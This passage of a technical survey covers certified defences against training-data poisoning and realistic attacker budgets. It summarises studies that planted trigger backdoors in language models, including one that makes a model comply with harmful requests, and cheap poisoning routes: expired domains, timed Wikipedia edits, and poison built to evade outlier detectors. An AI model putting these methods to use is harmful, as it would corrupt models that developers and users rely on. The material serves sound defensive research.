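Suppose a spam filter θ has an average clean loss of 0.05, and the worst email that could pass the outlier filter has a loss of 2. With ε = 3%, the bound is 0.05 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.11. Steinhardt and colleagues use the hinge loss, which is at least 1 for every misclassified example, so the error rate is at most 11%. If an email with a loss of 20 could pass, the bound would be 0.65, which is nearly useless.

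An algorithm searches for the θ that gives the lowest bound. In each round, it finds the passing example with the highest loss, then adjusts θ to reduce that loss. The examples it finds form a real attack, so the developer can compare the damage from that attack with the worst case the bound allows. When the loss is convex, meaning that it has no misleading local minima, the training loss this attack causes approaches the bound.

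The convexity assumption excludes ordinary neural networks, because an attacker might steer their training into a bad local minimum. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) and later methods that track parameters through training do not assume convexity.

#### The two assumptions

Step 1 requires enough data for clean training loss and test loss to agree. Steinhardt and colleagues cite a standard result that limits the gap, with probability 1 − δ, to:

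ρR × (√(4/n) + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n))

Here ρ limits the size of the parameter vector and R the size of the input vector. With 13,007 examples and δ = 5%, the gap is at most 0.028 × ρR. That is minor if ρR is 1, but if ρR is 10 the gap could be 0.28, more than twice the bound in the spam example. The result also assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as the clean training data. A new style of spam would violate that assumption even without an attack on the training set.

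Step 3 requires that removing clean outliers hardly changes the model. An aggressive filter may delete the only examples of a rare but legitimate kind of email, so that the model does worse on that kind than the bound allows. A developer with a trusted dataset can check the assumption by training on that dataset with and without the filter.

#### Results with a perfect filter

Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the filter the true centroids, which no real defender would know. On MNIST-1-7 (handwritten 1s and 7s) and Dogfish (photographs of dogs and fish), none of their attacks pushed test error above 4%, even with ε = 30%. The certified limits were 7% and 10%.

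IMDB, a set of 25,000 film reviews labelled by sentiment, was far easier to attack. Adding 3% poisoned data raised test error from 12% to 23%, even though every poisoned review passed the perfect filter. The reviews contain 89,527 distinct words, most of them irrelevant to sentiment, so an attacker has many ways to build a harmful example that stays close to the centroid. Robustness on one dataset is therefore weak evidence of robustness on another.

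The calculation requires the clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues present it as a way to compare defences at the design stage and say that it does not guarantee the performance of a deployed system.

### How much malicious error any learner can tolerate

Some limits apply to every algorithm, however much data or computing power it has. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, consider a learner whose training examples are each replaced, with a fixed probability, by whatever an adversary chooses. The learner must cope with any distribution of clean data. They prove that it can guarantee an error below e only if the malicious share is less than:

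e / (1 + e)

For a target error of 10%, the limit is 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1%. For a target of 1%, it is about 0.99%.

A simplified version of their proof uses 1,000 clean emails, of which 100 mention an invoice. Suppose that all invoice emails are spam, and the attacker adds 100 more labelled "legitimate". Now suppose that all invoice emails are legitimate, and the attacker adds 100 more labelled "spam". Both cases produce the same 1,100 emails, so no algorithm can tell the cases apart. A filter that guesses wrongly misclassifies 10% of clean emails, although the attacker needed only 100 of the 1,100 examples, or 9.1%.

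Classifiers that may answer at random can halve the error in this result. A filter that flips a coin for each invoice email is wrong on about 5% of genuine mail in either case. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, proves that no larger reduction is possible in general. With a malicious share η, the optimal error is ½ × η/(1 − η), half the lowest error a deterministic classifier can achieve.

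An attacker who can choose which examples to corrupt does more damage. Learning theorists call this "nasty" noise. For a noise rate of η, Blanc finds an optimal error of 1.5η for a learner that must handle any distribution, but only η for one designed for a known distribution. At η = 3%, these errors are 4.5% and 3%, so knowing the clean distribution reduces the error by a third. Even then, *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) notes that the adversarial noise rate is essentially a floor on achievable error.

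Other premises about the errors or the data change the limit much more:

- If errors are random label flips, some useful classes of rule can be learned at any noise rate below 50%.
- If the learner sees examples of only one class, the limit can collapse. For rules of the form "has feature A and feature B and …" over 100 features, Kearns and Li show that a target error of 10% allows a malicious share of only about 0.1%.

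When poison makes up 23% of the training set, no deterministic classifier can guarantee an error below 30% on every distribution. Steinhardt and colleagues could certify an error of 7% at that level of poisoning on MNIST-1-7 because they fixed one dataset with well-separated classes and gave the filter the class centroids. These assumptions about clean data account for the difference, so they need evidence at least as much as the poisoning budget does.

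### Estimating an average from contaminated data

Training repeatedly averages gradients, so a method that can estimate an average despite poisoned data can also make training more robust. The usual starting point is Huber's contamination model, in which a share ε of the data comes from an arbitrary distribution and the rest comes from the clean distribution. From here on, ε is a share of the whole dataset.

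A single huge value can move an ordinary average by any amount. A robust method can ignore implausible values, but it needs an assumption about which values are plausible. Suppose 99% of a company's expense claims are for £50 and 1% are for £1,050. Either all the claims are genuine and the true mean is £60, or an attacker planted the large ones and the true mean is £50. In both cases, the genuine claims have a standard deviation of at most £100, so assuming that limit can't rule out either explanation. Any estimate will therefore be wrong by at least £5 in one of the two cases.

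If the developer could only say that the standard deviation is below £1,000, the attacker could plant claims of about £10,000, and the unavoidable error would rise to about £50. Without a limit on the variance, the error is unbounded. The error also grows with the square root of the contaminated share. At 4%, the attacker could use claims of £550, and the two possible means would be £50 and £70, twice as far apart as at 1%.

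The algorithms for data with many features rely on the same premise. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) describes one that finds the direction in which the data vary most. If the variance there is larger than clean data could produce, the algorithm removes the examples responsible. This test requires a figure for the clean variance.

Stronger premises give smaller errors. If the clean data follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, extreme values are so rare that the error grows only in proportion to ε. Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, give an explicit bound for the median of n values whose clean standard deviation is 1. With 95% confidence, when ε and 1/√n are small:

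error ≤ √(2.1π) × (1.36/√n + ε)

| Contaminated share | 10,000 values | 1,000,000 values |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.035 | 0.003 |
| 1% | 0.061 | 0.029 |
| 3% | 0.112 | 0.081 |

Collecting a hundred times as many values reduces the error by 90% when the data is clean, but by little more than a quarter when 3% of it is contaminated. This is because collecting more data from the same sources also brings in more poisoned data.

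#### When the share is unknown

The guarantee depends on ε, although the median can be computed without it. Luo and Gao point out that ε is not identifiable, meaning that no amount of data would reveal it. For example, if the planted values followed exactly the clean distribution, the data would look the same as if no values had been planted.

A developer can still ask for an interval that is valid for any share up to a cap, which Luo and Gao set at 5%. They prove that the shortest such interval shrinks in proportion to:

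1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε))

The first term remains even if the data are perfectly clean, because the interval has to allow for possible poisoning. Halving that term means raising n to the fourth power, from 10,000 values to 10^16. A developer who knew the data were clean would need only 40,000.

*Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) extends this to many features and finds a computational limit as well. Efficient algorithms can estimate the average about as well as possible without knowing ε. But for a broad class of algorithms, making the guaranteed region around that estimate steadily smaller takes more than polynomial time. A robust training method may therefore work well in practice, but its developer needs outside evidence about ε to quote a useful bound.

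### When most of the data may be corrupted

When half or more of the data may be corrupted, no method can in general guarantee a single correct answer. Suppose half of a restaurant's reviews average two stars and the other half average four. If either half could be fake, you can't tell which one is from the reviews alone.

Charikar and colleagues use list-decodable learning for this case. The algorithm returns a short list of answers and guarantees that at least one is close to the truth. If a share α of the data is genuine and its variance is at most σ² in every direction, the list has on the order of 1/α candidate averages, and the error of the best one is at most a constant times:

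σ × √(ln(2/α) / α)

The error is about 3.3 times larger when 10% of the data is genuine (α = 10%) than when 50% is. With enough data, it does not grow with the number of features. This works because planted examples close to the genuine ones can shift the answer only slightly, while those far enough away to shift it more form a separate cluster. If at least 51% of the data is genuine, one candidate answer is enough.

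#### What a small trusted sample buys

A few verified examples can be enough to identify the right candidate on the list. Charikar and colleagues call this semi-verified learning and estimate that the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. In the restaurant example, a few reviews from confirmed diners would usually show whether two or four stars is right.

The same few trusted examples would give a poor estimate on their own. With 2,048 features and 100 trusted examples, their average would typically be off by √(2,048/100), or about 4.5 standard deviations. The large untrusted dataset makes the estimate precise, and the trusted examples help identify which of the competing estimates from that dataset to use.

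The candidates may all be imprecise, in which case even the best one is a poor answer. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) identifies this as the reason earlier semi-verified methods had large errors. The guarantee can also be uninformative for classification. In an example with a linear classifier, Charikar and colleagues found that their bound was no better than the loss of a model that gives both classes equal probability for every input.

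The verified examples must also come from the clean distribution. If the attacker can influence which examples the developer verifies, the developer may select the attacker's candidate.

### Measuring clean data on poisoned data

Most developers compute centroids, variances and cluster shapes from the dataset they are trying to protect. An attacker can then change both the training examples and the standard for what counts as normal.

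Steinhardt and colleagues measured the effect by repeating their image experiments with centroids computed from the poisoned data:

| Dataset | Error before the attack | True centroids, ε = 30% | Poisoned centroids, ε = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 1% | At most 4% | 40% |
| Dogfish | 1% | At most 4% | 22% |

The attacker placed most of the poison at one point, which moved a centroid and rotated the slab until examples far outside the original region could pass. The datasets were still robust when ε was 5% or less. The circularity therefore matters most when the attacker controls a large share of the data.

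Smaller attacks work on other data. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five common outlier detectors, all fitted to the poisoned data. Adding 3% poison raised the test error of a linear classifier from 3% to 24% on Enron, a set of spam and legitimate emails, and from 12% to 29% on IMDB. They used two ways to evade detection:

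- Against detectors that look for isolated examples, they put many poisoned examples in the same place. Each then had close neighbours and seemed normal.
- Against detectors based on overall statistics, such as distance from a centroid, they searched for the most damaging examples that would still pass. A few per cent of poison hardly moves those statistics, so the attacker can predict the threshold.

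Older attacks, designed without any defence in mind, failed against the same detectors. A filter that has stopped every known attack may therefore have been tested only against weak ones. However, Koh and colleagues gave their attacker the clean training data and the test set, which a real attacker may not have, and they note that a human might spot some of the poisoned examples.

One response is to extract a clean subset from the suspect data first. *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) observes that most defences need a clean base set and proposes a method, Meta-Sift, to find one. Meta-Sift assumes that a model trained only on clean data will have a high loss on poisoned examples. In the paper's experiments, the method could confidently select about 5% of a dataset as clean, which was enough for most existing defences. But the high-loss assumption is itself a claim about how poison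 differs from clean data, and the paper leaves open whether an attacker could design poison to evade Meta-Sift.

### Telling a backdoor from a natural feature

Backdoors raise a deeper problem because the planted pattern need not be abnormal in any sense. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues pasted hats onto cat photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection, and kept the correct label "cat". The trained model tended to classify other things with hats as cats. The model would have learned the same association from a dataset in which many cats happened to wear hats.

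An attacker may not need to change the training data for a model to behave as if it had been backdoored. Khaddaj and colleagues show that adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet model label it "tennis ball", because of how that class looks in the original, unpoisoned dataset.

They conclude that every backdoor defence relies on an assumption about the data or the attack, whether or not its designers state it:

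| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples form separate groups in the model's internal representation | An attacker who knows the defence can make them overlap |
| The trigger is small or has a particular form | A hat is large and natural |
| Poisoned examples do not help accuracy on clean data | Correctly labelled poison can help |
| Features found in many clean examples are enough for good accuracy | Some important features are rare |

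The last row is their reading of partition aggregation. Levine and Feizi's vote-counting proof does not need this assumption, but the ensemble is accurate only if it learns from features common enough to appear in many partitions.

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They call a feature strong if adding one more example that contains it greatly changes the model's output on other examples with that feature. If some natural feature is stronger than the trigger, they argue, it would make a better backdoor, so a defence has no reason to prefer removing the trigger. This reasoning suits someone who wants to remove weaknesses of any origin, but someone investigating whether an attack took place would still want to distinguish the trigger from a natural feature. An attacker can also try to keep the trigger weaker than a natural feature,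 which would violate the assumption.

In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion by proving that no detector can work against every possible attacker, except when the data can take very few different values. They add that this does not rule out detection in specific scenarios.

*RPP* (2026) guarantees that it will detect a poisoned example if the trigger's size falls within a certain range and an inequality about the model's outputs holds. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that backdoors planted through data lack the protection of cryptographic ones. A model has to learn the trigger from examples, so a defender with enough representative examples of triggered inputs could learn it too. Both results address a narrower problem than the general one, because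 they make assumptions about the trigger's size or about access to triggered inputs. When no such inputs are available, the second paper points to methods that remove a backdoor without detecting it first.

### Evidence for a clean-data premise

An independently collected reference sample gives the most direct support, because poison in the main dataset cannot affect it. The sample has to be independent at every step from the data's source onward, so 1,000 examples set aside from the same web scrape do not qualify.

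A reference sample is much better for checking some properties than others. A thousand examples can estimate an error rate of 5% to within about 1.4 percentage points, with 95% confidence. Estimating the centroid of data with 2,048 features from the same examples would leave a typical error of 1.4 standard deviations, too much for a precise filter. If the concern is general degradation of one trained model, testing the model on the sample is more direct than relying on any bound. The bound is still useful for comparing defences before an attack and for models the developer has yet to train.

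The sample can also test a specific suspicion. Suppose hats appear in 1% of the collected cat photographs and in none of 300 reference photographs. If hats were equally common in both populations, a reference sample of that size would contain no hats only about 5% of the time. The test only works if the analyst already suspects hats, and a difference may have an innocent explanation, such as the collected photographs having been taken in winter.

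Agreement between sources offers weaker support. A developer with data from ten suppliers can compute the centroids and variances separately for each. If one supplier's figures differ sharply from the rest, the difference needs an explanation, but it does not prove poisoning, because suppliers may serve different populations. Taking the median of the ten figures limits the influence of any single supplier. Agreement is weak evidence if all ten suppliers copied from the same website, or if the attacker contributed data to each of them.

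Statistical tests can check some assumptions about noise. *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (Goel, 2025) presents a learner that tests its own assumptions. The test must accept any dataset that fits the assumed model, and whenever it accepts, the learner certifies that its classifier is optimal. The efficient version covers linear classifiers, Gaussian inputs and label flips whose probability stays below one half, so it does not cover an attacker who inserts arbitrary examples.

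Whatever the evidence, the developer should recompute the bound over the range of values that it leaves open. In the earlier spam example, with a clean loss of 0.05, the bound on the loss varies as follows:

| Largest loss that passes the filter | ε = 1% | ε = 3% | ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 1.05 |

If the evidence cannot rule out the bottom right-hand corner, the bound allows any error rate. At ε = 3%, showing that the filter stops everything with a loss above 2 lowers the bound from 0.35 to 0.11. Reducing ε from 3% to 1% without showing this lowers the bound only to 0.15.

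Not knowing a constant can also slow the rate at which a guarantee improves with more data. Wang, Chai and Gao (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model*, study a weaker attacker, who can shift the values of some observations but not the random measurement noise in them. If both the contaminated share and the variance of that noise are unknown, no valid confidence interval can shrink faster than n^(−1/8). Halving its length then takes at least 256 times as much data, compared with four times for clean data. Repeated measurements of a few trusted items, which would establish the variance, may therefore help more than a much larger dataset.

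## How much of the data an attacker can corrupt

Every bound described so far assumes that an attacker stays within a poisoning budget. This is an empirical claim about the attacker's access to the data, and whether it holds depends on how the developer collects data, who can contribute, and how much money or effort contributing takes.

Three quantities are easy to confuse:

- Access is the most data an attacker could corrupt.
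- The attack requirement is the amount of corrupted data with which a known attack succeeds.
- Tolerance is the amount of corruption the certificate covers, such as the radius of 50 for the bank's fraud report.

To justify relying on a certificate, a developer has to show that access is no greater than tolerance. The attack requirement doesn't affect that comparison. Suppose the certificate's tolerance is 50 messages, an attacker could plant 80 in the bank's training data, and the best known attack needs 300. The bank is probably safe from that attack, but the certificate doesn't guarantee its safety because access exceeds tolerance, and a better attack might need only 60 messages.

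The amount of data that demonstrated attacks need to corrupt still indicates how urgent a shortfall is. If an attacker can corrupt more data than the bound tolerates, but far less than any demonstrated attack needs, the defence is unproven. If the attacker can corrupt more than a demonstrated attack needs, someone could carry out that attack today.

### Counting documents or measuring shares

Studies of poisoned language models have usually set the attacker's budget as a share of the training data, such as 0.1%. A language model with 13 billion parameters might train on 260 billion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. To supply 0.1% of them, an attacker would have to plant about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. If the attacker needs a fixed share, larger models are harder to poison because they train on more data.

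Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that view in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each combination of model size and data amount, they tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, with three random seeds each.

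The attack was a backdoor that made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. Souly and colleagues measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, and a rise of 50 already meant visibly degraded text.

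With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The same number of poisoned documents was enough for every model, even though their share of the training data fell by a factor of more than 20 from the smallest model to the largest. Halving or doubling the clean data for a given model also made little difference. This may be because clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so adding more of them does not contradict the poison.

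Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different backdoor. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The attack needed more poisoned examples when many were packed into one batch, perhaps because the model then took fewer training steps on poisoned data.

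#### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is the shorter training stage that turns a model trained on web text into an assistant. The data often come from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate. Researchers have studied how feasible this is less than they have studied the feasibility of poisoning web data.

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples required. According to the curve they fitted to these results, the number needed for an 80% success rate rises from about 30 to about 34. They warn that the form of the curve is sensitive to the choice of data and of allowed mathematical operations. With GPT-3.5-turbo and the German backdoor, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for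 every dataset size from 1,000 to 100,000.

#### Limits of the finding

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs depends on the learning rate, and later training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues lowered the learning rate for GPT-3.5-turbo by a factor of 16, the number needed rose from 20 to 90. Continued training on clean data slowly weakened the German backdoor in Pythia, and 100,000 clean fine-tuning examples almost removed the Llama backdoor when all the poisoned examples came at the start. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 100 examples of the correct behaviour were enough to substantially weaken a backdoor.

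The backdoors were also simple. A more complex one, such as one that makes an AI agent act maliciously only in certain situations, might need more documents. The experiments did not establish whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive the full safety training of a commercial model.

Because of these limits, a risk assessment could overestimate or underestimate the threat. An attacker may need more than 250 documents to do something useful, but 100 documents could still be harmful even though they failed in one experiment.

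#### When a share is the right measure

Bounds on average error rightly depend on the poisoned share, because poison meant to degrade a model in general has to outweigh the clean data. The two measures can make the same attack look very different. In the earlier spam example, an email with a loss of 20 could pass the filter, which made the bound 0.05 + 20ε. At a poisoned share of 0.00016%, this bound is only 0.00003 higher than it would be with no poisoning, and it could be correct even for a model with a working backdoor.

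A developer worried about backdoors should therefore state the budget as a count. A share is also easy to misread because the number of documents it allows grows with the dataset. "At most 0.01% poisoned" allows 10 poisoned documents in a dataset of 100,000 but 100,000 in a dataset of a billion, and few developers will have evidence that supports both limits.

### What access to web data costs

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) directly measured attackers' access to training data. They found two cheap ways for an attacker to get chosen material into a dataset that other people will train on.

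#### Buying expired domains

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions. The maintainers don't distribute the images because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, so each user downloads them from the original sites. When a site's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy the name and serve different images from the old addresses, which the dataset still pairs with the original captions.

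Carlini and colleagues looked up the domains in ten such datasets and priced the ones for sale. For less than $60 a year, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of any of them. For LAION-400M, which lists 408 million images, that is about 41,000 images at roughly 0.15 cents each. A budget of $1,000 bought more:

| Dataset | Release | Images listed | Share for $1,000 (at least) | Images for $1,000 (at least) |
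|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 0.61% | 610 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.05% | 204,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 0.10% | 747,000 |

FaceScrub has the largest exposed share of any dataset in the table but the smallest exposed count. COYO-700M was already exposed on the day of its release, because it took nearly a year to collect and some of its earliest domains had expired by then.

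Carlini and colleagues simulated the attack on their own copy of LAION-400M to test whether corrupting a small share of the data is enough. They picked images whose existing captions suited the attack and whose domains cost at most $1,000 in total, then replaced those images. When they poisoned 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, the trained model gave a targeted image the attacker's chosen label in 60% of cases. A similar attack made a filter flag a chosen image as unsafe in over 90% of cases.

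They also bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests, without serving any poisoned data. They counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned. They searched CC-3M and LAION-400M for traces of earlier attacks and found none.

#### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Developers who train on Wikipedia use its official snapshots. English Wikipedia makes these on the 1st and 20th of each month, copying articles in a fixed order over nearly a day. Carlini and colleagues could predict when a given article would be copied, usually to within about 30 minutes. An edit made just before that moment stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer reverts it soon afterwards.

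The attacker has to make an edit early enough to be included in the snapshot, but late enough that volunteers don't have time to revert it first. Using 18 months of edit history, Carlini and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of malicious edits would end up in the snapshot with the best timing. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

The researchers made no edits themselves, and they expect bans and edit rate limits to stop anyone from poisoning 6.5% of the encyclopedia. But an attacker who needs a fixed number of documents has a much smaller task. At a 6.5% success rate, about 3,850 timed edits would put 250 poisoned articles into a snapshot. That is a lot of edits for one account, but perhaps not for several hundred.

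#### What changed afterwards

Carlini and colleagues reported the problem to the maintainers of all ten datasets. Six, including LAION-400M and CC-3M, then published a cryptographic hash of each image, and the most popular download tool gained an option to check them. A user who checks the hashes discards any image that has changed since the maintainers recorded it, which stops the expired-domain attack. Three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper had no such hashes.

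Hashes reduce an attacker's access to the data only if someone checks them. FaceScrub included hashes, but only one of the six most popular scripts for downloading it verified them. Checking also discards a lot of data. Of the 3.3 million images originally in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files exactly. Most of the other 1.8 million had probably been changed harmlessly, for example by resizing. Hashes also don't help against images that were poisoned before the maintainers recorded the hashes.

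For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying articles in random order, or delaying each snapshot's release while trusted editors revert vandalism. Giving editors one day instead of five minutes to revert edits would raise the share of reverted edits from 50% to 90%.

The prices and expiry rates date from 2022 and 2023, so a developer shouldn't copy them into a current assessment. Someone with the list of addresses can easily repeat the measurement by checking which domains have expired, looking up their prices and calculating how many examples a given sum would buy.

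### Realistic budgets in federated learning

In federated learning, many devices or organisations, called clients, train a shared model without handing over their data. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends the resulting parameter changes to a server, which averages them. An attacker can poison a client's data or, with deeper access to the device, falsify the changes it sends.

Research on attacks that degrade such models had often assumed that the attacker controls 20% to 50% of clients. In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues compared this assumption with real systems. Google's keyboard app has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25% of them. At the paper's estimate of $25 for a cheap device, those phones would cost more than $6 billion. An attacker could instead infect other people's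 phones, but would then have to avoid detection and keep up with changes to the app. Someone with that much access could make money more directly through bank fraud or ransomware.

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.1% of clients a realistic upper limit for data poisoning, and 0.01% for attacks that falsify parameter changes. At these levels, even plain averaging was fairly robust. On CIFAR-10, data poisoning reduced accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1%, and falsified changes reduced it to 82.9%.

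The limits are expert judgements about cost, based on surveys and discussions with practitioners, not counts of compromised phones. They apply only to attacks on overall accuracy, and only if the operator has already dealt with fake accounts. For a backdoor, the number of compromised phones may matter more than their share, and 0.1% of a billion phones is a million. Souly and colleagues trained on one central dataset, so their experiments do not show whether this holds in federated learning, where each round uses a small random selection of clients and a compromised phone may rarely take part.

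A percentage limit also makes little sense for small groups. If 50 hospitals train a model together, one compromised hospital is 2% of the clients. For groups like this, Shejwalkar and colleagues rely on contracts that bind the members and professionals who maintain their systems. This is a different kind of evidence from the cost of buying phones, and a developer would need to check it for each member.

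Their most practical finding is that data poisoning had a negligible effect on CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, when up to 1% of clients were compromised, even if each held 1,000 times as much data as an average client. They recommend capping the data per client as a simple defence. A cap also lets a developer convert a limit on compromised clients into a limit on poisoned examples, which most certificates require.

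### The gap between attacks and certificates

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) applies partition aggregation to language models. It uses a slightly simplified form of the radius rule, in which a vote tolerates k changes if the winner leads by at least 2k + 1 votes.

To tolerate 250 changes, the winner therefore needs a lead of 501 votes. That takes at least 501 models, and all 501 must agree. With 20 models, the largest possible lead is 20, which is enough for nine changes but not for ten. (Levine and Feizi's version allows ten if the winning class also wins ties.)

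An ensemble of 501 models would be a poor substitute for one large language model. If a developer divided 260 billion tokens among them, each model would receive about 520 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, 500 times smaller than the 13-billion-parameter model the ensemble would replace.

Ghitu and Wicker report guarantees on a smaller scale. In one setting, they certify over 90% of cases against a chosen harmful output when the attacker can make up to nine changes. In another, they certify an AI agent's use of software tools when the attacker can change up to 0.5% of the dataset. This 0.5% is not directly comparable with the 0.00016% because the percentages refer to datasets of very different sizes.

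#### Why 250 documents might not defeat an ensemble

An ensemble of 20 language models might withstand 250 poisoned documents, even though the certificate can't guarantee it. The certificate allows for the worst case, in which one poisoned document controls a model's vote. In the pretraining experiments, however, 100 documents were too few to plant the backdoor in even one model. If a hash spread 250 documents evenly over 20 partitions, each model would train on only 12 or 13 of them.

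An attacker who knew the hash could concentrate the documents instead. To be sure of overturning a unanimous vote of 20 models, the attacker would have to change 11 of them, which takes 2,750 documents at 250 per model. Even if slightly more than 100 per model were enough, it would take over 1,100.

The margin could be much smaller in fine-tuning. At the highest learning rate that Souly and colleagues tried, about 20 poisoned examples planted the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, and 11 times 20 is 220. These figures all extrapolate from single models to ensembles, so they are rough guides to what an experiment might find.

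Direct evidence also favours the ensemble. Ghitu and Wicker found that dividing the data and voting reduced the success rate of practical backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%, though this does not guarantee similar protection against attacks they did not try. The certificate covers up to nine changes. A developer has only experiments to go on for anything between that and the unknown number of changes that would break the ensemble.

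### What counts as one change

A certificate counts changes in a particular unit, usually one training example, but attackers rarely corrupt examples one at a time. Someone who steals a contributor's password controls everything that contributor submits, and someone who buys a domain controls every image on it.

Suppose the bank's training set contains 24,000 messages, 60 from each of 400 contributors. As before, the bank assigns each message to one of 200 partitions by hashing its content, and the fraud report has a radius of 50.

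A single compromised contributor can exceed that radius. Adding 60 poisoned messages to the honest ones makes 60 changes, and replacing 60 honest messages makes 120, since each replacement counts as one removal and one addition. Even if the attacker didn't control where the messages went, 60 added messages would land in about 52 different partitions on average. An attacker who knew the hash could adjust the wording until each message landed in a different partition.

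So the bank can truthfully claim that the prediction withstands 50 malicious messages, yet it has no guarantee against one malicious contributor.

#### Partitioning by contributor

The bank could instead assign messages to partitions by contributor, so that all 60 messages from one person go to the same partition. A compromised contributor can then change only one vote, no matter how many messages they send or whether they replace old ones. If the votes are the same as before, the radius is 50 contributors. At 60 messages each, 50 contributors account for 3,000 messages, an eighth of the dataset.

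The votes would probably change, because each model would learn from about two people instead of 120 messages drawn from everyone, and people write differently. If the models agreed less, the radius would fall. But even a radius of ten contributors would cover 600 messages in their original form.

Hashing the identities would also leave about 27 of the 200 partitions with none of the 400 contributors, so the models for those partitions would have no data. The bank can avoid this by using fewer partitions, or by fixing the list of contributors in advance and assigning two to each partition. The fixed list works only if the attacker cannot add people to it.

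Guarantees based on differential privacy also depend on whether they are defined per message or per contributor. If the privacy parameter ε is 0.1 per message, 60 messages from one contributor can multiply the probability of an error by up to e^6, or about 403. A developer who wants protection against whole contributors has to define the privacy guarantee so that datasets differing in one person's entire contribution count as differing by one item.

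#### Fake and stolen identities

A radius of 50 contributors gives little assurance if one attacker can pose as 51. The radius has to be counted in units that are hard to fake. Free accounts with unverified email addresses are easy to fake, so accounts that require a signed contract, a payment or an identity check are a much better unit.

Banks already check their customers' identities, so inventing 51 customers would be difficult, but stealing 51 passwords might not be, because one phishing campaign can reach every customer at once. The evidence for the budget therefore has to cover both how hard it is to create an identity and how many existing identities could be compromised together. Contributors who share an employer, a software supplier or a login service may all be compromised at the same time, so it is wrong to multiply their separate probabilities of compromise as though they were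 independent.

For web data, the domain might be the natural unit for counting what an attacker can corrupt. A certificate that covers the corruption of 50 domains is stronger than one that covers 50 images, but one buyer can acquire many domains, as the attacks by Carlini and colleagues show. To justify a budget of 50 domains, a developer would need to know how much a 51st would cost and which attackers could not afford it.

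An insider who can edit the stored dataset bypasses any of these counts.

### Copies and generated data

One harmful action can produce many training examples without further effort by the attacker, most simply when other sites copy the poisoned content. If 300 websites reproduce a poisoned news article, a scraper collects 300 documents. If the copies are identical, hashing their content assigns them all to one partition, where they can change only one vote. But if each site adds its own header or date, the hashes differ and the copies can reach many partitions.

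Removing duplicates before training reduces the problem, but it can undermine the proof. Most methods for finding near-duplicates compare documents with one another, so whether one document stays in the dataset depends on others. Suppose the bank groups similar messages and keeps the oldest from each group. An attacker could merge two groups by inserting a message that resembles messages in both. The bank would then keep one message instead of two, and might discard a legitimate message from a partition to which the attacker added nothing.

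A single insertion can cause several changes in the final dataset. To keep the certificate valid, the developer can either divide the radius by the maximum number of changes one insertion can cause, or assign the data to partitions first and then remove duplicates within each partition separately.

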